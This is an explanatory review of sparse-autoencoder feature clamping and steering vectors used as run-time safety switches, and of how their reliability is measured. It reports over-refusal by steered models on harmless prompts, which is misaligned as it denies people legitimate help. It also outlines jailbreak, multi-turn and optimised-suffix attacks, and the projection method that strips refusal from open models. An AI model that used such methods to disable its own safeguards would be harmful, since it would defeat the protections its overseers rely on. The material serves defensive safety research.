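# Can feature-level safety switches reliably suppress harmful output from language models?

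## What is a feature-level safety switch?

A feature-level safety switch is a change to a language model's internal computations, made while the model runs and intended to prevent harmful output. It alters the intermediate numbers that the model computes between request and reply, but leaves the text of the request and the model's weights (the numbers that training fixes) unchanged. For example, it might hold a component at zero if researchers have labelled it as descriptions of drug manufacture, or hold a component associated with refusing at a high value. Steering is the general name for run-time changes like this.

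Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it further on examples. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) explores an alternative because trained refusal often fails on requests unlike the training examples. A switch needs no retraining, and an operator can turn it up, down or off.

### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list is the beginning of the token's residual stream. Every layer of the model reads the list as it stands and adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

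x̃ = x + Attn(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The attention part, Attn, brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The second part, MLP, is a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the finished list into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, and repeats the process. The list at a given layer and token is called an activation, written h.

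Each layer only adds to what earlier layers wrote, so what one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them writes its opposite. A change at a single layer can therefore alter everything after it. A later layer can also write back what the change removed, which is why Arditi and colleagues erased something at every layer when they wanted to remove it completely.

### Directions, features and the sparse autoencoder

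An activation with three numbers is an arrow in three-dimensional space, and real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A direction is an arrow of length one in the same space. The dot product v·h measures how far an activation h extends along a direction v. Much of the work on steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. If this is true, the dot product would measure how strongly a concept, such as the topic of bridges, is present at a given token.

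Finding the directions is the hard part. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. Individual neurons would then respond to mixtures of concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared a random subset of the directions it found with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of those directions, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

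Their tool for finding directions was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on recorded activations of the first. It has two halves. The encoder E turns an activation h into a much longer list z, whose entries are the features:

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder D then tries to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum, in which each feature contributes its own direction dᵢ:

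D(z) = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training penalises the SAE for the distance between h and D(z) and for total feature activity. The second penalty pushes most features to zero on any given token. Researchers don't specify which concepts the features should represent, but they hope the few that remain active correspond to something a person can recognise.

The rebuilt activation never quite matches the original. The difference is the reconstruction error e, so that by definition

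h = D(z) + e

The reconstruction error can be large. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues built a much smaller SAE for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, with 24,576 features, 32 of them active at a time.

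### Clamping, adding and removing

Clamping fixes a feature at a chosen value c whatever the input. The procedure is to encode the activation, overwrite one entry of z, decode, and put the error back:

h′ = D(z with zᵢ set to c) + e

Suppose an activation is h = (4, 2, 1). Feature 1 points along the first axis and has the value 4, feature 2 points along the second axis and has the value 2, and the SAE has no feature for the third axis. The reconstruction is therefore (4, 2, 0), and the error is (0, 0, 1). Clamping feature 1 to 0 changes the reconstruction to (0, 2, 0). Adding the error gives h′ = (0, 2, 1), and the model continues from there. The third value is still 1 because the clamp can't change any part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct.

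Researchers keep the error because without it the model would run on an approximation of its own activations, and any change in behaviour could come from the approximation instead of the clamp. Templeton and colleagues left the error unchanged, O'Brien and colleagues added it back, and *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) describes keeping it as standard practice. However, any part of a harmful behaviour that is represented in the error reaches the later layers intact.

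Two other operations need no SAE. One adds a fixed vector to the activation, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector v is called a steering vector when it comes from comparing two sets of prompts, usually as the difference between their average activations. The other uses projection to remove the activation's component along v, h′ = h − (v·h)v. The table shows the effect of all these operations on the activation above and on a second one in which feature 1 is weaker, where v points along the first axis.

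| Operation | Result on (4, 2, 1) | Result on (1, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp feature 1 to 0 | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Clamp feature 1 to 10 | (10, 2, 1) | (10, 2, 1) |
| Add −4v | (0, 2, 1) | (−3, 2, 1) |
| Remove v by projection | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |

Addition makes the same change to every activation, so it overshoots on the second one. Clamping a feature to c adds (c − zᵢ)dᵢ, because the decoder is a weighted sum, so the size of the change depends on how active the feature already was. Projection gives the same result as clamping to zero here only because the directions in this example line up with the coordinate axes. With v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) instead, projection turns (4, 2, 1) into (2.08, 2, −1.56), which changes the third number, and no clamp in this SAE can do that.

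Studies measure strength on different scales, and a strength of 10 can be negligible in one model and drastic in another. Templeton and colleagues measured clamps in multiples of the highest value that the feature had reached on ordinary text, and typically worked between −10 and 10. They usually had to go beyond the observed range to get an interesting effect, and at around 100 times the maximum the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. O'Brien and colleagues settled on values of 10 and 12, which are raw feature activations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, added vectors of length up to 1,000 in a small Qwen model, where the average activation had a length of about 1,577, but only up to 10 in a Llama model, where the average was 35.

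Studies also differ in where they intervene. Templeton and colleagues clamped features at one layer but at every token, including those in the user's message, so the switch affects how the model processes the question as well as how it writes the answer.

### Lowering harm, raising refusal, waiting for a trigger

Some switches lower a feature associated with harmful content. For example, Cui and colleagues worked with a switch that clamps biology-related features to suppress a model's answers to questions about hazardous biology. Other switches raise a feature associated with refusing. O'Brien and colleagues did this in Phi-3 Mini.

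Clamping a harm feature to zero changes nothing on tokens where the feature is already zero, because c − zᵢ is then zero. This switch therefore has little effect on harmless text, but it also misses harmful requests that don't activate the feature. Clamping the feature to a negative value acts on every token, but it pushes the model into states it seldom reaches by itself. Clamping a refusal feature to a high value also acts on every token of every conversation, including harmless ones.

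There is evidence that the two kinds of switch also act on different parts of the model's processing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises 2025 work in which Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction's tokens and a separate refusal direction at the tokens just after it. Some attacks suppressed the refusal while the model still internally represented the request as harmful. Moving one direction successfully is therefore weak evidence about the other.

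A conditional switch stays off until a trigger activates it. The trigger can be a classifier that judges the prompt, which O'Brien and colleagues tried in an initial study. It can also be the activity of another feature, which Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) lists among the variants still to explore. The condition is meant to spare ordinary requests the side effects of steering.

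Unlike these methods, a probe measures an activation without changing it. A probe is a small classifier that often computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and compares the result with a threshold. On the activation (4, 2, 1), a probe that looks along the first axis returns 4, and the activation remains (4, 2, 1). The model's reply doesn't change unless the result is set to trigger something else, such as a refusal message or a conditional switch. An SAE feature can be used either to change the model's behavior or as a probe. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* contrasts pinning a feature high to change what a model does with shutting the model down when a feature fires too much. The second use requires a more reliable feature, because every activation that triggers the alarm has to be a correct detection, including the many weak ones that people seldom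 inspect.

### How a feature gets its label

A trained SAE's features are numbered but not named, and researchers usually name one by looking at the texts that activate it. Templeton and colleagues ran public web text through Claude 3 Sonnet, collected the passages on which each feature was most active, and looked for what those passages had in common. Claude wrote most of the short descriptions in their catalogue of safety-relevant features, and people wrote the rest. The descriptions are of subject matter, such as "Descriptions of how to make (often illegal) drugs", and many begin with "Mentions of" or "Discussion of". Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into them, since knowing about lies is different from lying. Their web text also contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, where a safety switch has to work.

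For four hand-picked features, they checked the match more closely by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activating passages per feature on a scale from 0 to 3. Strong activations fitted the proposed meaning well, and weak ones less so. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature activates when text fitting its description appears. For a switch that lowers a harm feature, this reliability matters more than the match they graded, because the switch does nothing where the feature stays inactive.

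After reading the passages, researchers usually run a steering test. In the standard protocol, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe it, they label a feature from the contexts where it is most active, then do one run in which they steer that feature alone at a typical strength. The label is therefore based mainly on where the feature is active, and Anthropic cautions that this may not match what the feature causes.

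O'Brien and colleagues instead chose a feature by measuring its effect. They recorded the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens while Phi-3 Mini refused one plainly dangerous request. They then clamped each feature to 12 and counted refusals on a sample of 250 test prompts. For their main experiments they chose feature 22373, which is described as a refusal feature because it raised the count the most. This is a better basis for a switch than reading passages, although it establishes only what the feature does at that strength and on prompts like those 250.

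### Where the technique came from

Steering vectors came before SAEs were applied to large models. In 2023, Turner and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Rimsky and colleagues each published methods for changing a model's behaviour by intervening on its activations. Refusal was among the behaviours that Rimsky and colleagues steered. Anthropic's earlier SAE demonstration had used a transformer with a single layer.

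In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then in commercial use. In their best-known demonstration, they clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Their tests of a feature for programming errors were more informative about cause and effect. When they turned the feature up, the model reported an error in correct code, and when they turned it far down, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output that the program would have produced without it. They also compared features with steering vectors built from a few examples, in seven cases where feature steering was already known to work. The vectors did about as well in two cases and failed to steer usefully in five. This choice of cases favoured the features, and Templeton and colleagues noted that vectors built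 from more examples might match or beat them.

The following month, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled much of the refusal behavior in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its average activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. They did this at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the vector that worked best on separate validation prompts. Removing its direction by projection made the models comply with harmful instructions they had previously refused. Adding the vector made them refuse harmless instructions, including a question about the benefits of yoga. Arditi and colleagues used the finding to strip refusal out of open models, but it also suggested that a defender could strengthen refusal.

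Later work suggests that the single direction found in 2024 is an effective way to act on a mechanism with several parts. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), also summarised in *Minionese*, found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, from safety policy to plain inability, and finds a distinct direction for each. Steering along any of these directions still leads to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. An SAE analysis traces this to a core of features that all the kinds share, though each kind also has features of its own.

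Building a switch no longer requires training an SAE. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen list public collections of ready-made SAEs for the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families of open models. Two of the three SAEs they used came from the base version of the model, which had not been trained as an assistant, and they had to apply these to the assistant version.

### The assumption under test

Every safety switch of this kind assumes that controlling the labelled feature controls the behaviour. Cui and colleagues make this assumption explicit by distinguishing two properties of a set of features. The set is a causal handle if changing it changes the behaviour, and a complete bottleneck if, once it is clamped, no small further change to the activations can bring the behaviour back. Most demonstrations of steering establish the first property. O'Brien and colleagues claim only this property when they write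 that a feature "mediates" refusal. They mean that intervening on the feature reliably changes the behaviour, though other features may be able to produce the same behaviour. A safety switch needs something closer to the second property, at least for the inputs that users and attackers will supply.

Clamping a feature to zero does not always prevent harmful output, as the earlier example can show. Suppose the later layers write a harmful answer whenever the first number of the activation plus five times the third is more than 4. The clamp changes the activation from (4, 2, 1) to (0, 2, 1), which lowers this sum from 9 to 5, so the harmful answer still appears. If the threshold were 6, the same clamp would prevent it. Feature 1 is zero after the clamp in both cases, so we can only tell whether the clamp worked by checking the model's output.

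## What would count as reliable suppression, and how is it measured?

A switch reliably suppresses harmful output if, at one fixed strength, the model seldom produces such output in response to requests from users and attackers, still answers harmless requests, and keeps its other abilities. No single number measures all three, so researchers run the model on several sets of prompts, with the switch on and off, and score the replies in several ways.

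### The usual measures

The refusal rate on harmful prompts is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Many studies report the opposite figure, the compliance rate. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé), a study of steering meant to make models refuse less often, defines compliance as a reply without a typical refusal phrase, such as an apology. This rule is easy to apply, but it depends only on the reply's wording and doesn't measure whether the reply would help someone cause harm.

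A second model, the judge, reads each reply and gives it a harm score, which rates how harmful the content is. Goyal and Daumé use Llama Guard 2, which Meta trained to detect harmful content, as the judge and define safety as one minus the harm score.

An attack, or jailbreak, is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce a harmful answer, so it depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a tester tries ten rewordings of each of 100 harmful requests. If 40 of the 1,000 prompts succeed, and those 40 cover 30 of the requests, the rate is 4% per prompt but 30% per request.

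The refusal rate on safe prompts measures over-refusal. Without this measure, a switch that made the model refuse everything would look perfect. The most informative safe prompts, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play, resemble harmful ones.

Benchmark accuracy measures general ability. Two common benchmarks are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and GSM8K, which has maths problems that the model answers in its own words. A benchmark is useful only if the unsteered model does reasonably well on it. Gemma-2-2B, one of the models Goyal and Daumé tested, scored 0.00 on GSM8K before any steering, mainly because it didn't follow the required answer format. No switch could have lowered that score, so Goyal and Daumé also graded the answers more leniently. Steering still made little difference.

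For each measure m, Goyal and Daumé report the change that steering causes:

Δ = m(steered model) − m(unsteered model)

### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three kinds, according to what must stay the same when the switch is on. Their examples are about steering that reduces over-refusal. A safety switch is meant to increase refusal, so the last column of the table applies their definitions to that case.

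| Kind | What has to stay the same | Steering that reduces over-refusal | Switch that raises refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | The model still solves maths problems | The model still solves maths problems |
| Control | Behaviour closely related to the target | It still refuses plainly harmful requests | It still answers the prop-knife question |
| Robust | The related behaviour, on changed prompts | It still refuses when the harmful request comes with a jailbreak | It still answers when the prop-knife question comes in another language |

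When steering is meant to reduce over-refusal, a jailbreak therefore tests robust specificity, because the model's refusal of harmful requests should have stayed the same. For a safety switch, refusing harmful requests is the target, so a jailbreak tests whether the switch works outside the conditions it was built on. A reliable safety switch has to pass that test as well as the three in the table.

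Few studies have measured all of this. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks and found that eight had checked fluency or benchmark performance, two had checked control specificity, and none had checked robust specificity. Checking robust specificity matters because, in their own experiments, steered models mostly still refused plainly harmful requests but were less likely to refuse under jailbreaks.

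### One strength for every test

An operator doesn't know whether the next request will be harmless, plainly harmful or a disguised attack, so a switch needs one strength setting for all of them. In a fair evaluation, the researcher therefore chooses that setting using prompts that appear in none of the tests, then keeps it fixed for every test.

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, a benchmark for steering under changed prompts, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose the strength that gives the best control on held-out data. When several strengths do about equally well, they prefer one whose neighbours also score well. Goyal and Daumé try five strengths on validation prompts and keep the one with the largest gap between compliance with requests that only look harmful and compliance with requests that are harmful. They therefore account for the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless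 ones when they choose a strength, whereas Ding and colleagues choose for control alone and check for damage to other abilities afterwards.

Retuning the strength for each test hides the trade-off. Consider a made-up switch with two settings:

| Measure | Weak setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses plain harmful requests | 85% | 99% |
| Refuses reworded harmful requests | 50% | 90% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 4% | 40% |

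A researcher who picked the better setting for each row would report 99%, 90% and 4%, but neither setting achieves all three. An operator would have to choose between a switch that misses half of the reworded requests and one that blocks 40% of harmless requests.

Choosing the strength on the test prompts can also inflate the measured refusal rate. Suppose five settings all have a true refusal rate of 90%, and a researcher tests each on a separate sample of 100 prompts. The best of the five will score about 93% on average, purely by chance. Tuning on attacks can cause the same problem. Goyal and Daumé suggest tuning the strength on jailbreaks as a natural remedy for the weakness they found, but warn that the result may not carry over to new attacks. A switch tuned this way needs to be tested on kinds of attack that the tuning didn't include.

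### Errors in scoring the replies

Phrase matching can mistake a harmful answer for a refusal if the model apologises first, and a refusal for compliance if the model declines in unusual words. Steering makes both errors harder to predict because it can change a model's style. A switch that suppressed apologies but not refusals would raise the measured compliance rate without making the model more helpful to an attacker.

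A judge model avoids the dependence on set phrases but makes errors of its own. If the true share of harmful replies is p, the judge misses a fraction m of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless ones, then

measured rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If 1% of replies are harmful (p), and the judge misses 10% of the harmful replies (m) and flags 3% of the harmless ones (f), the measured rate is about 3.9%, and roughly three-quarters of the flagged replies are harmless. The rarer the failures, the more the result depends on the judge's false alarms. Comparing the rates with the switch on and off removes the problem only if m and f stay the same, and they may change if steered text differs from the judge's training text. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the replies, including some that the judge did not flag.

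Reading the outputs can change a result considerably. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran an automatic detector for one kind of broken text, in which codes replace content, on 2,400 outputs from a model steered in random directions. The detector flagged six, but when they read those six, they found that three contained ordinary English phrases in brackets, such as an abbreviation for "fiscal year".

Broken text causes a larger problem because the usual measures score it differently. Suppose a model replies to 100 harmful requests with 60 standard refusals, 10 harmful answers and 30 passages of nonsense. Phrase matching gives a compliance rate of 40%, since the nonsense contains no refusal phrase. If the nonsense happened to repeat one, it would be counted as refusal. An accurate judge gives a harm rate of 10%, since the nonsense contains nothing dangerous. The harm rate makes the switch look successful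 even though it has partly worked by breaking the model, so broken replies need to be counted separately.

The standard detectors for broken text miss much of it. The version that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined flags a reply if it is shorter than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or contains a run of at least 21 identical characters. Text that repeats whole phrases passes all three rules. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured this kind of repetition by lexical diversity, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. When they amplified three features together in a small Qwen model, lexical diversity on everyday tasks such as recipes fell to 0.35 of its unsteered level, but the detector flagged 0% of the output as broken. The features concerned philosophy and introspection, not safety, but the three rules don't depend on topic.

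Lexical diversity isn't a sufficient check by itself, because it and the standard detector pick up different kinds of damage. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strongly suppressed the same three features, diversity stayed at 95% of the unsteered level, but the detector flagged 31% of the outputs.

A third check measures how predictable the text is to the unsteered model, but it can favour the wrong outputs because repetitive text is easy to predict. In one case the steered model produced only scattered words separated by commas, yet the text was 1.3 times as surprising as normal output, under Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's limit of 2. Output in a new, partly coherent style scored 6.8 and failed. Goyal and Daumé measure fluency by perplexity, which is also based on predictability, so a good fluency score in their study doesn't rule out repetition.

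Multiple-choice tests are easier to grade than free text, but they don't measure what the model writes. Ding and colleagues use them throughout. The model sees a question with a target answer and its opposite, and the score is the probability it gives to the target. A model can favour the option that describes refusing and still write a harmful answer when a user asks for one. Over hundreds of tokens of free text, it can also drift away from a refusal or start repeating itself, and a multiple-choice test can't detect either. MMLU has the same limitation as a check for side effects.

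Ding and colleagues measure robustness by retention, the score on changed prompts divided by the score on plain ones, and require at least 0.80 in the worst case. This ratio can be misleading because guessing between two options already scores about 0.5. In one Gemma configuration, the refusal score fell from 0.58 on plain prompts to 0.48 on encoded ones. Its retention of 0.83 passes, even though the model did no better than guessing on the encoded prompts.

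Such a score could mean that the switch stopped working, or that the model couldn't read the encoded question. Running the unsteered model on the same changed prompts would help separate these explanations, but Ding and colleagues report scores on changed prompts only for steered models. This baseline can differ greatly between models. Goyal and Daumé report that, without steering, Llama-3.1-8B had a safety score of 0.97 on plain harmful prompts and 0.55 when the prompts included jailbreaks. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the scores were 0.95 and 0.92. If a safety switch scored 0.60 under the same jailbreaks, that would be a small improvement in the 8B model but a severe loss in the 3B model.

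An evaluation therefore needs at least four scores, measured with the switch off and on for both plain and changed prompts. The difference between off and on shows what the switch contributes, and the score with the switch on shows how much risk remains. Steering with a random vector of the same length is a useful further comparison. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's tests on a Qwen model, strong steering in random directions lowered lexical diversity to 0.65 of normal, so strong steering can cause some of the damage whatever its direction.

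### How much a test can establish

Even with perfect scoring, a test without failures doesn't show that a switch never fails. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others, the probability of no failures in 100 trials is (1 − p)^100. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

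A perfect score is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. For larger tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials without a failure. A small test can easily miss a rare event. For example, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's detector for codes flagged none of 240 outputs in a pilot run, then later flagged six of 2,400. At a rate of 6 in 2,400, a run of 240 independent outputs would contain no flags about 55% of the time.

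The bound is too low if trials tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 100 trials are five rewordings of each of 20 requests, and all five rewordings of a request always give the same result. The test then contains only 20 independent trials, and the bound rises from 3% to about 14%. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used 12 samples for each of eight prompts to estimate how often a model produced a disclaimer. Treating all 96 samples as independent gave a 95% interval of 79% to 93%, and allowing for the shared prompts widened it to 77% to 97%. Neither calculation covers kinds of prompt the test didn't sample.

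The second calculation concerns an attacker who can try again. If a switch fails on 2% of rewordings and the failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

If a safety switch fails on 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one failure in 50 attempts is about 64%. This figure is too high for a randomly chosen request when failures are concentrated in a few requests. Suppose the switch fails on 20% of the rewordings of one request in ten and never fails on the other nine. The average is still 2% per attempt, but the probability of at least one failure in 50 attempts on a randomly chosen request is only about 10%. For an attacker who wants the answer to one of the vulnerable requests, it is almost 100%. An attacker who learns from each refusal can also do better than 64%, because later attempts then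 have more than a 2% chance of success.

A perfect score on 100 independent prompts is consistent with a failure rate of 3%, and at that rate 50 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep this chance below 5%, the failure rate per attempt would have to be about 0.1%, and demonstrating that would take roughly 2,900 independent trials without a failure. Goyal and Daumé's jailbreak test used 2,500 prompts, but they made these by combining 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests, so the test provides less evidence than 2,500 independent prompts would.

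## Do the switches work on standard safety tests, and how does the result depend on their strength?

Turning up a refusal feature makes a model refuse more harmful requests on standard safety tests. But at the strengths where the gain is large, the model also refuses many harmless requests and gets worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues measured all three effects in Phi-3 Mini at several strengths.

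### The Phi-3 Mini experiment

They trained SAEs on six layers of the model and kept the one for layer 6 because its training loss was far lower than the others'. This SAE did little damage by itself. When they ran the model through it without clamping anything, accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.8% to 66.5%, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.5% to 85.7%.

To choose among the 52 features from a single refusal, the researchers tested them on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them framed as fiction or role-play. Only 13 features raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts above the 57.5% measured without steering, and four of those reached just 58%. Feature 22373 raised it most, to 97%, followed by feature 20528, at 84%.

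They then tested feature 22373 at two strengths on WildGuard, XSTest and TruthfulQA. XSTest includes harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A classifier identified refusals on WildGuard, and GPT-4o judged the XSTest replies.

| Measure | No clamp | Clamp 10 | Clamp 12 |
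|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful prompts, WildGuard | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Refuses harmful prompts, XSTest | 90.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Refuses harmless prompts, WildGuard | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Refuses harmless prompts, XSTest | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |
| Multi-turn attack success, average | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |

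The 250 search prompts came from the same WildGuard test set as these results, so the refusal rates may be slightly inflated, but the increase is far too large for that to explain it.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a strength of 10 as the best balance and suggest 12 where safety takes priority. Going from 10 to 12 raises refusals by about 5 percentage points on harmful WildGuard prompts and by 28 points on harmless ones, and it halves the maths score.

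Even clamp 10 would block many harmless requests in ordinary use, because most requests are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, clamp 10 would block about 32 more harmful requests and about 3,400 more harmless ones at the WildGuard rates. The number of harmless requests blocked would probably be lower in practice, since many of WildGuard's harmless prompts are written to look suspicious, but a switch with these error rates could hardly be left on for all users.

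### Longer conversations and automated attacks

The multi-turn test used Crescendo, an attack in which another model builds up to a harmful request over as many as ten turns. O'Brien and colleagues ran 90 to 110 conversations on each of five topics and counted an attack as successful if the target model produced the harmful content in any turn.

| Topic | No clamp | Clamp 10 | Clamp 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
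| Incendiary weapon | 87.6% | 76.2% | 45.5% |
| Malware | 79.8% | 41.4% | 40.4% |
| Extremist manifesto | 66.7% | 50.9% | 42.6% |
| Blaming women for the gender pay gap | 23.7% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Vaccine misinformation | 21.9% | 17.8% | 17.2% |

Most of the average improvement comes from the first three topics. On the pay gap, the attack succeeded slightly more often at clamp 10 than with no clamp. With about 100 conversations per topic, the difference between two rates near 20% has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so chance could explain both this rise and the small improvement on vaccines. Even at clamp 12, the attack succeeded in at least 40% of conversations on the three other topics.

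A system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, lowered average multi-turn attack success to 29.4% without any steering. This figure is hard to rely on because elsewhere in the same study, a system-prompt baseline with identical single-turn scores has an average of 71.2%. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. The two measurements appear to be of the same setup, yet they differ by 42 points, which is more than the 23 points gained by clamping the feature to 12. The multi-turn results are therefore much weaker evidence than the single-turn ones.

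O'Brien and colleagues also tried two automated attacks, which required very different strengths. One attack adds a computer-optimised string to a harmful request. Clamping features 22373 and 20528 together at a strength of only 5 reduced its success rate from 53.8% to 8.0%, while MMLU accuracy stayed at 64.2% and GSM8K accuracy at 83.7%. But the attack optimised its strings against the unsteered model, so the result applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the switch. O'Brien and colleagues also don't report how often the model refused harmless prompts at this setting.

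In the other attack, a second model keeps revising its request in response to the steered model's replies. This attack succeeded 91.4% of the time without steering. The success rate fell to 82.0% with feature 22373 clamped to 6, 41.1% at 10, and 10.0% at 12. The switch worked well against this attack only at 12, which also halved the model's MMLU score. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test any one setting against both attacks, so their results don't show that a single setting can have both the mild side effects seen at 5 and the strong protection seen at 12.

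### Why did the benchmark scores fall?

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers, so they reject the explanation that it lost accuracy on MMLU by declining to answer. Accuracy also fell in every broad category of MMLU, including subjects with nothing sensitive in them. The steered model chose option C far more often than any other, although the correct answers were spread almost evenly over the four letters.

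The results by subject suggest that the model was not avoiding dangerous topics, because accuracy fell more in marketing (from 89.3% to 41.0%) than in virology (from 50.0% to 35.5%). Virology started closer to the 25% expected from guessing, but marketing also lost a larger share of its accuracy above that level (75% against 58%).

However, the absence of refusals doesn't rule out that the refusal feature interfered with the model's choice of answer. The MMLU prompts told the model to reply with a letter and included worked examples in that format, so a model under strong pressure to refuse could still follow the format and choose the wrong letter.

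To test whether the refusal feature in particular was lowering benchmark scores, O'Brien and colleagues clamped feature 216, which makes the model talk about Western philosophy. Scores fell again, in some cases further than with the refusal feature, and the researchers concluded that feature steering in general causes the damage. This is reasonable, but feature 216 is an imperfect control because it came from the same recorded refusal and also affected refusals. During the search, it raised refusals on harmless prompts from 6% to 30% and lowered them on harmful prompts from 58% to 34%. Several randomly chosen features would have been a better comparison, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* includes such controls.

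In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied feature 22373's natural value instead of clamping it. At a factor of 100, MMLU accuracy hardly changed, but refusals on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 21.6% to 32.8%, with no gain on harmful ones. At a factor of 500, MMLU accuracy was 1.8%. A preference for one letter can't produce a score so far below the 25% expected from guessing, so most replies must have contained no usable answer. O'Brien and colleagues don't report whether these replies were refusals, broken text or something else, so over-refusal remains a possible cause of the low accuracy.

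For GSM8K, where answers are numbers, a preference for one letter can't explain the lost accuracy either. The two steered answers that O'Brien and colleagues print, one correct and one incorrect, are both bare numbers, although the prompts contained examples with step-by-step working. If this is typical, the steered model may have lost accuracy because it stopped working through the problems, but two examples are too few to confirm this. At clamps of 10 and 12, there is good evidence that the model gave wrong answers instead of refusing, but the cause of the wrong answers remains unknown.

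### Choosing the feature

In O'Brien and colleagues' search, steering with feature 20528 produced the largest gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, about 67 points. The gap was 52 points for the unsteered model and 32 for feature 22373, the one they chose.

Clamping feature 20528 to 12 in the full tests made the model refuse 79.1% of harmful and 19.5% of harmless WildGuard prompts, with accuracy at 57.5% on MMLU and 76.9% on GSM8K. These side effects are much smaller than those of feature 22373 at the same clamp. Part of the difference may be that feature 20528 has a weaker effect at a given clamp value, since the two features' refusal rates converge at high values. Clamping both features to 12 produced the most refusals, 98.8% on harmful prompts and 90.3% on harmless ones, and reduced GSM8K accuracy to 8.3%.

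Bhargav and Zhu (2025), in *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*, select features by their activity. They ran Llama-3 8B on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and gave each of 65,536 features a score:

score = 1.0 × (difference in activity between harmful and harmless prompts) + 0.5 × (consistency of that difference)

Both terms are scaled to a maximum of 1. The plan was to turn down features more active on harmful prompts and turn up those more active on harmless ones. Bhargav and Zhu report that suppressing the top feature, number 35831, improved safety by 18.9% and general usefulness by 11.1%, which would mean a well-chosen feature avoids the trade-off between the two.

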